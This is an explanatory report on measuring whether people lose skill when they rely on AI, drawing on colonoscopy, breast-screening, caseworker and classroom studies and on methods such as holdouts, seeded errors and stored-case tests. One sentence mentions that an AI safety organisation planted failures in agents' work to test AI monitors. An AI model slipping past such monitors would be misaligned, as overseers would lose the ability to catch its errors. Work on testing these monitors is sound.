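Missing records can leave a result open to dispute for years. A Polish study reported that doctors found fewer precancerous growths in unassisted colonoscopies after their hospitals introduced AI. Critics objected that the patients before and after differed. They also pointed out that the study gave no withdrawal times, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Withdrawal time is how long the doctor takes to pull the instrument out, which is when most of the inspection happens.

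Some outcomes become known only long after the decision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI for their own research track defects in the AI's output, recording how serious each defect was, how long it took to find, and whether a person had reviewed the work. A city could keep the same record for its letters, though the record would include only errors that someone eventually found.

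### Ways to obtain an unaided result

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. An office could similarly switch off its AI one morning a week, which would maintain skill as well as measure it. But if the city only compares this year's AI-free mornings with last year's work, any difference could come from the season, a general trend or a change in who applies, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes about before-and-after studies.

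Employers may also resist. According to PBS, US government investigators found that two of the nine airlines they visited discouraged pilots from flying manually in normal conditions. The aviation regulator could not easily tell how often airline pilots flew by hand.

A randomised holdout deals with the differences between cases. Software picks a few at random, and staff handle those without AI. The gap between these cases and the rest measures how much the AI helps, however, which is not the same as deskilling. In the city's second year the gap is 25 points, but caseworkers lost only 10 points of unaided performance. To find out how much of that loss the AI caused, the city also needs a comparison group that hasn't started using it:

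effect of the AI = (*K*₁ − *K*₀ with AI) − (*K*₁ − *K*₀ without AI)

Suppose the first group falls from 80 to 70 per cent and the second from 80 to 77, perhaps because the benefit rules have become more complicated. The AI then accounts for 7 of the 10 points the first group lost. The city can create the two groups by drawing lots to decide which teams get the system first.

Holdouts can harm people when the AI is good. Based on the second-year figures, handling 1,000 applications without the AI would produce 250 additional wrong decisions. The city can prevent most of these by having the AI check each decision before anyone acts on it, although caseworkers who know about the check may rely on it. A hospital can't do this as easily, because the patient might need a second colonoscopy.

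Seeded errors test a different ability, noticing a mistake while the system is running. Airports have long used a version of this called threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of weapons and other banned items into X-ray images of real bags, then records whether the screener spots them. The UK regulates its use for cabin baggage, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page by the company that manages the pictures. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* found that judging an individual screener requires a lot of pooled data and a large, representative set of pictures. If the pictures look artificial, screeners may just learn to recognise fakes.

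Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. This is another reason for a city to plant only a few errors at a time. AI developers could also plant errors to test their own staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has planted failures in agents' work to test the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people those monitors report to.

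Tests on stored cases put no patient or applicant at risk, and everyone can be given the same cases. All breast screening readers in the UK must take part in one such test, PERFORMS. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, describe it as sets of 60 cases, typically with difficult cancers added, available twice a year. Audits of real work can take several years to classify a reader because only about 8 to 15 in every 1,000 women screened in rich countries have breast cancer, according to *Look how far we have come*.

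An artificial test is useful only if it predicts performance in real work. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared the PERFORMS scores of 447 readers with three years of their actual results. Readers who found many cancers in practice scored higher than readers who found few cancers and recalled many healthy women. This is good evidence for the test, but readers know when they are taking it and may be more careful than usual. The organisers also need new cases of similar difficulty each time, because readers may remember the old ones.

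### How many cases it takes

Suppose unassisted doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28 per cent of colonoscopies. A hospital wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 25 per cent. The formula for comparing error rates between two groups also works for two periods:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.28 − 0.25)² ≈ 3,400

The hospital needs about 3,400 unassisted colonoscopies in each period. If it performs 10,000 a year and switches the AI off for 5 per cent of them, collecting enough for one period takes almost seven years. The supplier will have replaced the model more than once by then. Smaller studies can detect only larger losses, such as a fall to 22 per cent, which would take about 810 cases per period to detect.

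The calculation also treats every case as independent. In reality one doctor's cases resemble each other, because she is consistently better or worse than her colleagues. If each doctor contributes *m* cases and *ρ* measures how alike one doctor's results are, the hospital has to multiply its sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 100 cases per doctor and a *ρ* of just 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98. Comparing two different groups of doctors would then take about 10,100 cases per group, which means 101 doctors in each group instead of 34. Following the same doctors through both periods takes fewer cases because each doctor's usual level cancels out, but differences in how quickly doctors lose skill may still add to the number needed.

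Few hospitals could do this alone, so most would have to pool their data. Fan recommends planning for small effects and expects studies of students to need thousands of participants. Fan first tried existing data on 181 students, who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap couldn't be used to measure AI's effect on the students' ability.

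### Other reasons for a low score

Measuring only the loss of skills misses never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill at all. Suppose two groups of trainees start at 50 per cent. After a year, those who trained with AI reach 55 per cent unaided, and those who trained without it reach 75. *K*₁ − *K*₀ is positive for the first group, so comparing them only with their own past would show progress. Only a comparison with the second group would show their shortfall. *Beyond Time Saved* proposes such a comparison for AI tools that write clinical notes. Researchers would test trainees on entry, follow programmes that have adopted the tools alongside similar ones that delay them, and periodically switch the AI off.

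Deskilling and never-skilling are harder to tell apart in one person. Greengrass suggests watching how fast the person relearns, because someone who once had a skill should recover it quickly with practice. This prediction comes from memory research and still needs testing on doctors who use AI. Never-skilling can also affect experienced doctors, who may not learn to recognize an unfamiliar disease if the AI always names it first.

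Someone may also score badly because she has stopped trying. If her score recovers as soon as she slows down or is offered a bonus for accuracy, she still has the skill. Wu and colleagues paid participants for correct answers in the final, AI-free phase of their experiment, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation for poor results there. Careless decisions harm applicants as much as unskilled ones do, but the city would need different remedies, because practice won't help a caseworker who has three minutes per file.

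Losing a skill can also be sensible. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. His example is encouraging, but we can learn little from it about patients who had complications before the technology was good enough to treat them this way.

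An organisation therefore has to decide which skills it still needs before it tests anyone. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats a worker's skill as a reserve for when the AI fails, so the value of that skill depends on how often the AI fails. Suppose the city handles 20,000 applications a year and the AI is unavailable for 1 per cent of them. A 10-point fall in unaided performance then causes about 20 extra mistakes. Suppose the model also makes about 1,000 errors a year. Caseworkers who catch a fifth of them instead of half miss 300 more. For this city, noticing errors matters much more than taking over when the AI is unavailable. The city should still test both skills, because it doesn't know how far noticing errors depends on being able to do the work unaided.

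### Who should hold the records

Records that can reveal deskilling also show how often each employee was wrong, how long she hesitated and how readily she accepted the AI's advice. Managers could use them to choose whom to dismiss. An employer may promise not to do this, but organisations commonly find new uses for data they already have, which Greengrass calls function creep. A doctor who expects her manager to read her first guess may leave out her doubts, and then the record no longer measures her skill.

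Greengrass would give clinicians control of their own records and keep those records out of appraisals and disciplinary cases. The only information shared would be anonymous results for groups large enough to hide individuals, and any reports of AI errors that clinicians choose to make. Fan proposes similar rules for students, with a research unit holding the data instead of the teachers who grade their work. Such promises may not bind a court. According to congress.wiki's summary, the Right to Override Act, a US bill, would limit the sharing of data showing which clinicians overruled an AI, but the logs could still be disclosed in malpractice cases.

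Greengrass would also make participation voluntary, which weakens the measurement because people who suspect they have lost skill have the most reason to decline. An overseer who sees only group figures also can't protect applicants whose files go to a reviewer who misses nearly every error. Greengrass leaves such problems to existing checks on competence, which breast screening has but a welfare office may not.

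A hospital can estimate one doctor's detection rate from 100 unassisted colonoscopies only to within about 9 percentage points, so an overseer loses little by seeing pooled figures from everyday work instead of individual ones. Where individual competence matters, a compulsory test on stored cases is fairer, because staff know the rules in advance and all face the same cases.

Using stored cases to measure skill also avoids a conflict between the caseworker's privacy and the applicant's interest in how her case was judged. Suppose a caseworker first judged an application to be sound, then changed her mind after seeing the model's score. The applicant would want to know this when objecting to the decision, but Greengrass's rules might keep it private. The applicant's claim seems stronger than the caseworker's, since the decision is about the applicant. The city could keep first judgements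 on real applications in the case file and measure skill only on stored cases.

### Does any law require it?

No general AI law appears to require organisations to measure how well people perform without AI. The EU AI Act's coming rules on competent overseers don't prescribe a test with the AI switched off. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that such rules can guarantee that a person can intervene, but not that the person can still tell when to. It recommends that organisations require regular practice without AI, just as pilots must practise flying without autopilot. That would help, but an organisation could hold an AI-free day every month without reviewing the results.

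Employers have some reason to test voluntarily if they depend on staff when the AI fails. But workers take their skills with them when they change jobs, as Singh and colleagues point out, so part of the benefit of preserving those skills goes to the worker or her next employer. In their model, employers may invest more in skill if workers choose jobs for what they will learn there.

Older rules for particular jobs come closest to a legal requirement. UK breast screening readers must take PERFORMS, and UK airports must work with seeded threat images, whether or not they use AI. A screening service that adopts AI will already have years of test scores to use as *K*₀. Most employers have nothing similar. A city that has used a model for three years can no longer find out how good its caseworkers were before adopting it, and can only compare them with caseworkers in a city that hasn't adopted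 one. Legislators who want evidence of deskilling would have to require deployers to test their staff before switching a system on.

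## What studies of deskilling have found

The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, because hospitals track how often each doctor finds an adenoma, and many doctors who have AI still do some procedures without it. The disputed Polish study mentioned earlier found that detection without AI fell, but a Norwegian study found no clear change, and a third study found that the strongest doctors improved.

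### A fall at four Polish centres

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, at four centres (reviewed in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that detects possible growths during the examination. From then on, the examination date determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with unassisted ones from the three months after.

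Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The measured differences between the two groups of patients don't explain the fall. Women made up 62 per cent of the earlier group and 55 per cent of the later one, and men are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised the later detection rate. The odds ratio from the raw counts is

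(145/503) / (226/569) ≈ 0.73

Adjusting for patient characteristics such as age and sex lowers it to 0.69, a slightly larger fall. Unmeasured differences could still explain the result. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

Critics also argue that the secondary results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced lesions fell significantly. The adenoma count is weak support for this objection. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by 20 per cent, almost the same proportion as the main measure, and the study was too small to rule out chance (*p* = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to turn into cancer, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. That is somewhat reassuring for patients,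 but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a loss of almost half.

The lack of data on withdrawal times is a more serious problem. If doctors inspected the bowel more quickly in the later period, they would have found fewer adenomas even if they were still just as good at recognising them. Zhou also cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. Doctors who carried this habit over to unassisted procedures might miss growths at the edges of the screen.

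If the fall is real, it also affects the evidence that AI improves detection. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when using AI and 36.7 per cent without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of such a gap could arise because using AI made doctors worse at unassisted examinations. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unassisted group had used AI before.

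### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because doctors can record this without waiting for laboratory results.

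| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 216/678 (31.9%) | 257/651 (39.5%) | 173/476 (36.3%) |
| Experienced | 304/1,075 (28.3%) | 291/1,088 (26.7%) | 284/1,045 (27.2%) |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their final rate of 36.3 per cent mostly reflects who performed the procedures, rather than a lasting gain. Three doctors with low initial rates did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. If all seven doctors had kept their initial rates, they would have found polyps in about 170 of those colonoscopies, close to the actual 173.

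The experienced doctors' rate fell by 1.1 points. A simple 95 per cent interval, which treats the procedures as independent, is

(0.272 − 0.283) ± 1.96 × √(0.272 × 0.728/1,045 + 0.283 × 0.717/1,075) ≈ −0.011 ± 0.038

The true change could therefore be anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 3. The estimated fall is slightly larger, about 1.8 points, after adjusting for how many procedures each doctor did. Pedersen and colleagues observed no significant deskilling, but their results don't exclude a moderate loss. A loss of 3 points, for instance, would fall within both the Norwegian and the Polish intervals.

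The studies also differed in when they tested doctors. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. The experienced doctors' final procedures came on average about four months after their AI-assisted ones, so a temporary loss could have disappeared by then. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill, as some doctors in the study found its sound signal disturbing.

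The size of the growths also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the detection of adenomas of 5 millimetres or less from 26.5 to 33.7 per cent. If doctors mainly stop looking for tiny growths when they have AI, the Norwegian measure would miss most of the loss. The effect on patients might also be smaller than we would expect from the Polish figure, because tiny growths rarely become dangerous.

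### The record that would settle the disagreement

Okumura and colleagues (2025) reported the most favourable results. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, they analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre over three years. Doctors who initially found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients learned faster and improved even in procedures without AI. Doctors with lower initial rates neither improved significantly nor got worse. No beginners took part, and the research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues object that over three years doctors may improve or decline for reasons unrelated to AI.

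| Study | Unaided results it recorded | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before AI, and while the doctors used it on other patients | Results after the AI's removal; withdrawal times |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Before AI, and after its removal | Unaided results during the period of AI use; growths under 5 mm; withdrawal times for patients who had tissue removed |
| Okumura and colleagues | During three years of AI use at the centre | A way to separate the AI's effect from that of ordinary practice |

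The most useful missing evidence is a study of unaided colonoscopies by the same doctors before, during and after a period of AI use, with a withdrawal time for each procedure and a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. If unaided detection fell during the period of AI use and recovered afterwards, the Polish and Norwegian studies could both be right. If the fall disappeared when researchers compared procedures of equal length, the doctors were hurrying.

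### Experiments on learning

Randomised experiments are better at establishing cause, but most involve people learning something new. They therefore provide more evidence about never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill in the first place, than about the loss of an established skill.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students an AI tutor for mathematics (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish school had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). According to Fan's summary, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent, compared with students who had practised without AI. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127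 per cent. Its users' exam scores were not detectably different from those of students who had practised without AI, so their much better practice scores were a poor guide to what they had learned.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. In a quiz afterwards without AI, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is large, at about 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group it could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The engineers with AI did not finish significantly faster, so less time on the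 tasks doesn't explain their lower scores.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults in total. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. Those who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for those who had not.

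Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass that test with the AI's help. This excluded 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it. In the second experiment, they screened people before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank, to 71 against 77 per cent. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 against 89 per cent.

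People who lost access to the AI may have lost motivation more than skill, since adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. In the first and third experiments, they also skipped significantly more problems, and they earned nothing extra for correct answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test anyone again later, so the effect might have worn off within the hour.

Other studies did include a delayed test. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code with or without AI. Two days later, 41 per cent of those who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of the others. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which could account for some of the difference.

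In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates the same limit of 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. On a test straight afterwards, students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later, when everyone worked without AI, they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). Nobody broke the rules in the second test, but some students did in the first, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain by almost half.

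The type of learning may partly explain the contrast with the other experiments. These students needed to understand new facts, which a chatbot can explain much as a tutor would. The engineers had to learn a skill, for which practice probably matters more. When Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning, they also found an average improvement in results, of 0.19 standard deviations. They also cite an experiment in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Junior caseworkers who review an AI's letters may likewise need more practice writing their own than senior caseworkers do.

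### Does it matter how people use the AI?

Several of these studies found that people who asked the AI for explanations kept or gained skill, while people who asked it for answers did not. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the engineers who had AI into six patterns of use. Those who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged between 24 and 39 per cent on the quiz, depending on the pattern. Those who asked about concepts or wanted the code explained averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. But each pattern describes only two to seven people, and the 86 per cent average comes from just two.

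Contractor and Reyes found the same contrast in essays. Students who had the AI do the work submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, without AI, their essays were slightly worse than the others'. Based on the paper's percentages, only about seven students had the AI do the work.

A much larger study, Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), had similar results. It followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Fan reports that signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller skill gains among people who seemed to use it in place of practice, but not among those who seemed to use it alongside practice.

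These results are hard to interpret because people chose how to use the AI. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they mainly wanted answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, and people who wanted hints solved 76 per cent. But the 37 people who reported not using the assistant at all solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the group that never had one. Hardly anyone in either group used AI, so AI can't explain the 12-point difference. The people who ignored the assistant were probably better at fractions or more motivated, even though Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in a short test at the start. Similar differences between people could explain why those who asked for answers did worse, and why, in the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who had requested help later solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who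 hadn't.

A stronger test is to steer randomly chosen people towards a particular way of using the AI. Contractor and Reyes identified six such experiments. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores didn't improve.

These experiments show that the design of a tool or its instructions can affect learning, but they don't fully explain why. Fan points out that researchers have randomised what the AI offers, but never how much of the thinking people do themselves. A tutor that only gives hints may make people think harder, but it may also make them spend longer on each problem or stop using the AI. It is plausible that people learn when they do the thinking themselves, and this fits most of the results, but no experiment has isolated that effect.

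### A trial of feedback on AI use

If the way people use AI matters, an organisation could try to change that use without restricting the AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports an August 2026 trial of this idea with 704 UK adults. They practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. The assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if someone explicitly asked for it.

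After each practice problem, some participants received feedback that described how they had used the AI assistant, explained what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. Others earned more points for doing more of the work themselves: a correct answer earned 10 points if they had not used the assistant or had asked only for general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

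| Condition | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Correct answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The researchers compared the two groups that received feedback with the two AI groups that didn't. Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of a correct unaided answer by half (1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). Both results are significant under the one-sided tests the researchers had announced in advance, but would narrowly miss the usual threshold under ordinary two-sided tests. The points had no significant effect on either outcome, though people who could earn them used the assistant less.

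Feedback brought people who used AI up to about the level of those who had practised without it. It is less clear whether feedback prevented deskilling, because the trial didn't establish that any would have occurred without it. The group that had AI but no feedback did slightly worse than the group without AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40 per cent of people in the group without feedback ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61 per cent in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues said they had used the AI mainly for answers. Having to ask explicitly for a complete answer may already have protected people's skills.

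It is also unclear how the feedback worked. It was meant to help people judge their own understanding, but it didn't make them significantly better at predicting their test scores. A city could, at little cost, show a caseworker how many of the model's last 20 drafts she had approved without changes. But the trial lasted only one session, and she might stop reading such messages after a week.

### Catching errors as a separate skill

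Most of these studies tested how well people do a task alone, which may not show how well they notice an AI's errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites aviation research which found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If AI has a similar effect on office work, a caseworker might still be able to write good letters herself but become worse at noticing when an AI has drafted a bad one.

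The quiz by Shen and Tamkin comes closest to measuring this skill. They included debugging questions because people who supervise AI-written code have to find its mistakes, and the gap between the two groups was largest on those questions. This is probably because the engineers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own. The result is suggestive, but the researchers had not planned the comparison. Finding a bug in a quiz is also easier than finding one at work, because the person taking the quiz already knows that something is wrong.

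Medical researchers have tested how people respond to an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes experiments in which the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong or when it missed a cancer. In another experiment, wrong advice from a model misled even doctors who had been trained in AI literacy. These results concern automation bias at a single moment, so they don't show whether the same participants would have caught more errors before they started using AI.

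None of the studies in this section measured what share of an AI's errors people caught before and after a period of using it. Researchers could get a similar measure from colonoscopy if the software stored every mark it made on the screen. They could then count the growths that a doctor found and the AI had not marked. If the software version stayed the same and the patients were similar, a falling count would suggest that the doctor was getting worse at noticing what the AI missed.

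A city could give its model to a randomly chosen group of caseworkers first and, after six months, have them and the other caseworkers check the same files with the model's recommendations, some of them wrong. Either group might do better, because the caseworkers who had used the model would have had less practice at judging files alone but more chance to learn where it tends to fail. If the city also tested both groups without the model, it could see whether knowing the model's faults makes up for any loss of unaided skill.
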